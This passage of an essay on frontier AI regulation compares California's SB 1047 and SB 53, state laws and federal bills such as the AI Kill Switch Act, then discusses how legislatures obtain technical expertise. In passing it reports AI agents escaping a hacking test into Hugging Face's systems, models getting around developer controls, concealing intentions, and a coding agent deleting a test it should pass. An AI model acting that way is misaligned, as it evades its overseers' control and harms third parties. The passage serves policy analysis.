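| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Written protocol, published with redactions | Published framework that the developer must follow |
| Shutdown | Ability to carry out a full shutdown | No such duty |
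| Release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published report on each new model |
| Liability | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Up to $1 million for each breach of the law's own duties |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Wiener added the new duties to publish and report within weeks of the working group's report, and they match its advice. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted at the time that his new proposals left out SB 1047's most disputed parts, such as developers' liability for harm. The working group's report does not explain those omissions, since the group neither endorsed nor rejected any bill. Wiener more likely left those parts out because he wanted a bill the governor would sign.

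Wiener's July text had required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them before the final vote, despite the report's support for independent checks. The revenue limit also has little basis in the experts' advice. They considered general thresholds based on a company's size undesirable, because a small company can build an influential model. The limit spares start-ups, a major demand of SB 1047's opponents.

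SB 53 also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had complained about laws that cover only the largest models. The bill's revenue limit narrows it further, so that complaint was probably not his decisive objection to the first bill.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* notes. Large developers had published safety plans before the law required them. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic posted a framework written for the law. The main change was therefore that a company could now face a penalty for breaking its own plan.

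The first public dispute came in February, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *Fortune*, the group claimed that OpenAI's framework required any model with such strong hacking abilities to have extra safeguards against acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

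Under SB 53, the company writes the rule it must follow. OpenAI's staff knew the technology well and still wrote a sentence that two careful readers understood differently. A company also has some reason to word its promises loosely, because the state can penalise only clear breaches.

There is little other evidence of how well companies comply. They send incident reports to the state's emergency office, which does not have to publish its first summary until 2027. Many incidents may not need reporting. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts if the model gets around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI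 might not have had to report it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing models that posed certain risks, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an audit requirement disappeared during months of talks that industry heavily influenced. New York did add an office to oversee developers, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

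Illinois restored the audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state's House had passed it unanimously (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The law requires independent auditors to check each year whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. The Center for American Entrepreneurship objected in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that nobody anywhere was yet equipped to carry out such audits credibly.

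The Illinois legislature allowed some time for this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start of the audit duty, a year after the law takes effect. The auditors' task is also fairly modest, because they check whether a company did what it promised, which is easier than judging whether its promises are enough. But the date does not depend on auditors being ready, and the EU had to postpone its high-risk duties because of a similar mistake.

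The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, compared the three state laws in October. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing test methods into a statute, but a weaker one against a shutdown duty, since a company's need to be able to stop its own servers is unlikely to go out of date.

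### The text of the AI Kill Switch Act

Congress took up the shutdown duty in July 2026 with the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a degree in computer science, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Several AI safety organisations support it, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A company must comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company must be able to stop the system from answering requests, cut off particular users, and shut the system down. It must also report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

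After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and officials would have no switch of their own. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. Disobeying the order can cost the company $20 million a day.

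The bill handles copies better than the first version of SB 1047 did. Its duties fall on whoever runs a model as a service, so a company that only publishes weights is not covered. A large cloud company that sells access to somebody else's published model may be covered, and it can stop its own copies. (SB 1047 had also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers' models.)

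The bill has the same ambiguity for a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. The company must be able to "shut down such technology", but the bill doesn't limit this duty to models that the developer controls, as California's did. A sensible official would read that limit into the bill. A regulation could also settle the point, because the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available when she or he updates the definitions. But Lieu and Moran could have copied a tested solution from the 2024 text.

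### Would the bill have covered the OpenAI incident?

The copy of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, at least a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The text also fits the incident badly, as one would expect if its drafters did not yet know about it. However, Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to the disclosure, made a few days earlier, and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction" to the incident.

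Under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they escaped. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents reached another company's computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers the whole episode. SB 53's exception for deception by a model is narrower and covers only tests designed to elicit that behaviour.

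DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that at least one of the models was also unreleased. An unreleased model has no outside users and earns no revenue. Even after release, the revenue test delays the duty to be able to shut a model down. If a company launches a model in February 2027 and earns $1 billion from it that year, the duty would begin in January 2028, when the company may already have replaced the model. Officials could avoid this by treating successive models as one system, but the bill does not require them to.

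SB 1047 handled this better because it required developers to have a way to shut a model down before they started training it. The federal bill leaves out that requirement and repeats a small part of the 2024 problem.

Some of its triggers are too broad. A covered incident includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. A coding agent that deletes a test it was supposed to pass might qualify. Another trigger is a system concealing an "intention", which researchers have no agreed way to detect. The response must be proportionate, which limits what officials can order in such cases, but companies would still have to report them.

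The bill also sets its deadlines in the wrong order. Homeland Security must issue binding shutdown rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to carry out a shutdown.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to stop a cyberattack quickly with such a law. He also feared a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the official minimum. The first objection is persuasive for a fast attack, since officials must determine that an incident has occurred before they can issue an order. But an incident may last for weeks, and a company may hesitate to switch off a product that earns billions.

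The government has also forced a suspension without such a law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The Kill Switch Act would at least specify a trigger, require a report to Congress and provide a way to go to court.

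### The rival bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, combines published safety plans with audits. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the newsletter writer amuse, large developers would need annual audits of whether they follow their plans. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the plans are good enough.

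The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power would cover unreleased models, and officials could act before any harm occurs. But they would first have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which is difficult without an agreed way to measure the risk.

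Much of the argument over the FRONTIER Act has concerned state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft by the same two sponsors would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A letter opposing the override was signed by 203 state legislators. The July bill would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and the new text had not been published.

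Other bills go further. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test the most powerful models before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Their criteria for superintelligence include the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

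None of these bills has become law. The Kill Switch Act was in committee at the end of August, and any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Lieu plans to keep pressing for his bill, and Moran now co-chairs a House group on AI safety. Wiener won a House seat in November and will join them in Congress.

Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump, whose administration wants light regulation, could still veto a bill (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

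## Ways of bringing technical knowledge into drafting

Few of the people who will vote on AI bills in the new Congress know the technology well. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Axios, 2026), Otterbein, Solender and Kight reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Exceptions include Representative Don Beyer, who went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning.

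Pallone replied that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated. That is a fair point about whether to regulate, but anyone who sets dose limits for a prescription opioid has to know pharmacology or ask someone who does. Using a chatbot teaches a legislator very little about how developers test a model or notice that an agent has escaped. Legislators need advice from people who know that work while they can still change the text.

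### Expert staff for legislators

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it on technical questions. Committee chairs, the office's director or its board could request a study. The board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Staff worked with outside advisers, reviewers and affected groups on each report, which could run to hundreds of pages. The report set out the options and their likely effects but did not recommend one. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Congressional Research Service, OTA produced about 750 publications, many of them shorter papers. For most of its last decade it had 143 permanent staff, plus contractors.

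Critics usually complained that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was slow. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) puts the average time for a full assessment at 18 months. At that pace, an assessment requested by a committee chair three months into a two-year Congress would have arrived about three months before the end. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often came well after the decisions. Defenders answered that the staff also gave briefings and testimony while a study was under way.

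Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, after Republicans had won the House on a promise to cut spending. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1995) put the office's budget at $22 million, less than 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself. Graves and Schuman think the cut was mainly symbolic, because the new leaders wanted to trim their own institution before making deeper cuts elsewhere. Some Republicans also resented OTA's criticism of President Reagan's planned missile shield and thought its staff leaned left.

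An expert office inside a legislature depends on funding from the people whose plans it may criticise. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) even though Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the cut, admitted that it had "done a good job". Packard said other agencies could take over its work. Charles Bowsher, who ran one of those agencies, the General Accounting Office (GAO), called this "not too feasible" while his own budget was shrinking, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported.

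GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office, took over some of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress gave it up to $500,000 for a trial assessment, and GAO consulted 35 outside experts on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. GAO completed only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 staff, which has since grown to more than 100, according to *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but no full replacement for OTA. The team also oversees federal research programmes and helps with audits, according to GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)* page, so only part of its time goes to advice on new technology.

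GAO as a whole is shrinking. It avoided a proposed 40 per cent budget cut but lost almost 200 employees, as FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reported in March 2026. Its 2027 budget request would fund about a tenth fewer staff than it had in 2024. GAO still plans to hire AI experts, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026). The *Tech FUTURES Act* (2026), a bill from July, would require GAO to keep operating its technology team. That requirement may offer little protection, because Congress stopped funding OTA without repealing the law that created it.

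Germany's experience shows that such an office can survive and work faster. Transformer reports that Germany kept its equivalent of OTA, and that the German office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Zach Graves, who co-wrote the 2020 report, estimates that a new OTA would cost close to $100 million a year. Congress could also hire more committee staff. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cited figures showing that House committees had half as many employees as in 1985.

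Fellowships cost Congress less because outside organisations usually run and fund them. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship also places people in federal agencies. A fellow can answer a question the same afternoon, which OTA could seldom do. But fellows serve one office for a limited time and take much of what they learned with them. Critics also object that some programmes have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good but asks why Congress borrows people it could hire.

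Pay is an obvious difficulty in hiring technical experts. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits, which let it compete for researchers who might otherwise have joined an AI company. Ordinary officials may resent colleagues who earn far more, though. The Institute mainly tests models and does not write laws, so its knowledge improves a bill only if the drafters ask for it.

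### Drafting together with the regulated

A government can invite the people it regulates to help write the rule instead of hiring experts. American federal agencies have a formal method for this called negotiated rulemaking. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommended it in 1982, drawing on work by the lawyer Philip Harter, and Congress wrote it into law in 1990.

An agency first identifies the groups that a rule would affect, often with the help of a neutral adviser. It then forms a committee of their representatives and an agency official, usually with no more than 25 members. The committee tries to agree unanimously on a text. If it succeeds, the agency normally publishes that text as its proposed rule, and anyone can still comment on it. The agency makes the final decision.

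Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected companies and campaigners to accept rules they had helped to write, which would save time and prevent lawsuits. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested this in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), looking mainly at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's negotiated rules took nearly as long as comparable rules it had written the usual way. Opponents challenged six of its twelve finished negotiated rules in court, a higher share than for its significant rules in general. Coglianese suggested that negotiation creates new disputes about who sits on the committee, what the committee agreed to, and whether the agency kept its commitments.

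Harter replied in 2000 that Coglianese had included cases in which the committee never agreed or the agency departed from the agreement. He also argued that some of the delay came after the committee finished its work, and that several lawsuits were minor and ended without a ruling. Coglianese answered that an evaluation of a method should include its failures. That seems right for an agency deciding whether to negotiate, since it cannot know in advance whether the committee will agree. Harter's count is more useful for learning what a successful negotiation achieves.

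Neither count shows whether negotiation brings better technical knowledge into a rule. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin provided closer evidence in 2000 with a survey of participants in eight negotiated and six conventional rulemakings at the same agency. Those who had negotiated reported learning more and generally thought better of the outcome. But people who have spent months on a text may be inclined to like it, and the survey did not measure whether the rules matched practice any better.

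Negotiating is also expensive, which favours large companies, and companies that do not exist yet are not represented. Because every member has a veto, the committee may avoid the hardest question. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did not have this problem, because independent chairs wrote it.

### When most of the experts work for the industry

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or bad faith when a company is the only one supplying detailed information about a rule, because officials come to see the problem as the company does. A company may also gain influence by offering officials well-paid jobs later or supporting politicians who favour it. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, industry had on average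 about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did.

AI companies have plenty of money for such contacts. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The total, $48.5 million, is slightly more than OTA's last full budget in today's dollars, although Google and Meta also lobby on many subjects besides AI.

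Critics of close cooperation with these companies argue that AI is especially open to capture because so many of its leading experts work for them. Congress cannot match their salaries and shares. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, gave Transformer the example of the chip maker Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but also earns money from the sales that export rules would restrict. The complaint dates back to at least 1963, when Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it.

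Drafters depend on companies more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. University researchers and government institutes know how models learn and how to test them, and can explain the general limits of a shutdown duty as well as a company engineer can. But only OpenAI's staff can say what its internal monitoring recorded last week. A drafter who gets general knowledge from outsiders and legally requires companies to disclose the private facts has to take much less on trust.

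Companies also lack some of the expertise that a rule requires. Bruun and Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, made this point about military AI on the ICRC's blog in 2026. Many governments want weapons makers to build AI systems that are "lawful by design". The two researchers found hardly any reference to the law of war on the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin, though such pages are an imperfect guide to whom a company employs.

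Separately, Bruun and Goussac argue that a manufacturer cannot settle in advance whether an attack is lawful, because that depends on where, when and how soldiers use the system. They therefore want governments to keep enough independent expertise to check suppliers' claims by running their own tests and legal reviews and requiring disclosure in contracts. This costs more than accepting a certificate, but without it a government can't tell an honest supplier from a careless one.

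### Testing a draft before adoption

A regulator can also learn how a rule will work by trying it out, as governments did with trial inspections before they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test a product on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and sometimes with lighter rules. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI.

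The best-known evidence on sandboxes concerns business outcomes. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied the British scheme and found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering it, but this does not show that the regulator wrote better rules. Most sandboxes test a new product against existing law. To test a draft law, officials would have to ask volunteers to follow the draft and record where it failed. The volunteers are likely to be more cooperative and better organised than the companies for which a rule is most needed.

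A table-top exercise costs less because nobody has to build or sell anything. Participants receive a scenario, take on roles and decide what they would do. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that combines red-teaming, where people look for ways to attack a system, with work on how to defend it and put it to use. The exercise concerned AI that would help monitor people and the environment for signs of disease.

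At the workshop, experts in biology, AI, security and government worked in groups of four or five through three sessions of about an hour each. In the first session, they played advisers to the Defense Department and chose the most useful AI capability. In the second, they played attackers looking for ways to misuse it, and in the third, government officials who had to deploy it safely.

Policy experts learned from the technical experts and also corrected them. They pointed out that one promising proposal needed legal powers the agency in the scenario lacked, and the group changed the plan. Another group, worried that an attacker might make the system display a false laboratory result, proposed that officials phone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. This check works even if the attacker has defeated every technical safeguard.

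The exercise also changed how some participants saw the threat. Public debate had focused on whether AI could help design a more dangerous germ. The groups playing attackers found that this particular technology would slow and complicate such a plan, and that a more realistic use was flooding the system with false alarms to hide a real attack.

Batalis and colleagues suggest that regulators could run the same exercise on a rule to find gaps and needless burdens. The evidence so far is one pilot, which did not test a draft rule. Its organisers assessed it themselves and did not compare it with an ordinary meeting of the same experts. But the pilot needed only a room, some moderators and a few hours of each expert's time, so regulators would lose little by trying the exercise.

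### Mechanisms that still need research

Some drafts fail before any trial because they depend on technology that does not exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 proposed ways of controlling AI through chips and data centres on a scale from ready to speculative. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how much computing power, so a law could require these records now. A tamper-proof meter that counts a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to spread widely enough.

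The paper proposes that legislators fund research on mechanisms that are not ready, rather than legislate as if they already existed. If they legislate too early, nobody can enforce the law, and the regulator loses credibility. The ratings are one engineer's judgment of the published literature, so a legislature would want a second opinion before relying on them.

American car pollution law is the standard counterexample. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90 per cent in major exhaust pollutants within roughly five years, although manufacturers said they did not know how to achieve them. The deadlines slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, probably much sooner than they would have without the law. Congress set a result that inspectors could measure at the exhaust pipe and let engineers choose the method, a choice they would not have under a law requiring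 a particular kind of chip meter.

### Leaving the detail to others

Legislators who recognize that they don't know enough can also leave the detail to others. They may delegate it to an agency with specialist staff, put it in a technical annex, like the one on identifying medical aircraft in the Geneva rules, or require each company to write its own safety plan. They may also require a review of the rules after a few years.

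Delegating technical decisions to experts takes some control away from voters, who can vote out the legislators who passed a statute but not the engineer who chose a reporting threshold. To limit this loss, the legislature can decide the main questions of value itself, require officials to publish their reasons, and keep a veto. These safeguards work only if legislators understand a technical change well enough to object to it, so the legislature still needs some expert staff.

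Companies and citizens also lose certainty. A developer that designs its monitoring around today's annex may have to rebuild it next year. In the United States, courts add to the uncertainty. For forty years they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Congress therefore has more reason to specify which details an agency may decide.

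Review dates work only if somebody does the review. Colorado passed a "sunset" law in 1976, under which state agencies would close unless legislators voted to keep them. Some 35 states copied it within about five years, but roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. A formula that updates a rule automatically avoids this work but can be wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's AI Act has no such formula for its computing-power threshold. If the threshold had doubled every six months from August 2025, it would have reached 4 × 10^25 operations a year later. That would have kept pace with the largest training runs but, like any higher threshold, would have missed more of the efficient models.

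Requiring companies to write their own safety plans draws on the knowledge of the people closest to the work. The best evidence comes from 14 American states that, in the 1990s, had laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, usually without obliging them to carry out the plans. In a 2007 study, Lori Bennear found that factories under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere in the country did. The difference faded after about six years, perhaps because managers had already made the easy improvements. A legislature that relies on company plans should therefore expect the early advantage to fade. It also lets companies choose the wording that inspectors will later have to enforce, as California did with SB 53.

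*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a standing international forum work out the technical detail, with AI researchers involved at every stage of regulating AI weapons. Participating governments would agree on how to test the weapons and update the tests as the technology changed, but each would test its own. The proposal covers any system that needs machine learning to function and uses it in decisions about lethal force, even if the system only advises a human.

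This definition avoids the long argument over "full autonomy", a threshold that would exclude most weapons now in use. But it might include a program that summarises intelligence reports for an officer planning a strike. The forum would also be voluntary, so a government that disliked a test could ignore it. The authors seem to recognise that some questions should not be left to a forum, since they want binding bans on AI control of nuclear launches and a ban on AI that commands soldiers. They also have their own interest in better rules, which they openly hope will protect civilian AI research from military restrictions.

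### Drafting an incident-reporting duty

These methods can be combined. Suppose a legislature wants developers of advanced AI models to report any case in which an agent enters a computer system without permission.

A technical adviser on the committee's own staff first asks what the reports are for. To warn other potential victims, the government needs a few facts within a day or two. To learn why safeguards fail, it needs a long report but can wait several weeks. The legislators decide whether to pursue one aim or both, because the decision depends on how much burden they are willing to impose.

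The adviser then interviews independent security researchers and engineers at several companies to learn how developers notice incidents. She also removes any trigger that nobody can detect. For example, somebody has proposed that companies report every model that "conceals its intentions". She keeps this requirement out of the bill and recommends funding research on how to detect such concealment.

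Next, the government invites developers, cloud companies, hospitals and other possible victims, and civil society groups to discuss a first draft. An official keeps control of the text, so no participant has a veto. The government publishes a record of each meeting, every objection, and the response to it. The developers object that an agent may enter a public website by mistake without doing any harm, so the official limits the duty to systems protected by a password or similar barrier.

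The draft gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. In a table-top exercise, staff from six companies receive the same imaginary incident and have to decide when the deadline falls, which shows that the time limit is less clear than it looks.

| Event | Time | Deadline if the 72 hours start here |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's server | Friday 18:00 | Monday 18:00 |
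| Monitoring software raises an alert | Saturday 02:00 | Tuesday 02:00 |
| An engineer reads the alert | Monday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| The company confirms that its agent was responsible | Tuesday 15:00 | Friday 15:00 |

The possible deadlines are almost four days apart. If the time starts at the break-in, it runs out before the company knows what happened, so the company cannot comply. If it starts at the confirmation, a company gains time by investigating slowly. The official therefore rewrites the rule to require that someone read every serious alert within 24 hours, including at weekends, and that the company send a short warning within another 24 hours. Here, the warning would arrive by Monday at 02:00. The full report can follow within 15 days.

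Three companies then follow the revised draft in a small sandbox for three months, without penalties. The official learns how many serious alerts they receive and how many are false. If one company gets 200 serious alerts a day, it will either hire more people or raise its software's threshold for a serious alert. The draft must then define "serious" more carefully, or companies could avoid the duty by changing a setting.

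The government publishes the new draft and the trial results for public comment so that people who did not take part can find what the participants missed, as security researchers did with the American export rule in 2015. For example, a university that runs its own models might ask whether the duty covers a student experiment.

The final law settles the questions that legislators should answer themselves: who must report, what counts as an incident, how quickly the warning must arrive and what the penalty is. An annex holds the reporting form and the technical definition of a serious alert. The agency can amend the annex after public notice, but the legislature can block a change. Each company's safety plan, which inspectors can check, names the people who will read alerts. The duty to report begins six months after the agency publishes the form, so companies never have to comply without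 one.

Eighteen months later, the agency reviews the results. If it has received 400 reports and acted on only ten, the definition of an incident is probably too broad. If victims or journalists have revealed 12 incidents and companies reported only seven of them, officials investigate the other five. A company that never saw an alert may need better monitoring. If a company read the definition differently in good faith, the text has a fault. If a company knowingly failed to report, the agency should penalise it and keep the wording.
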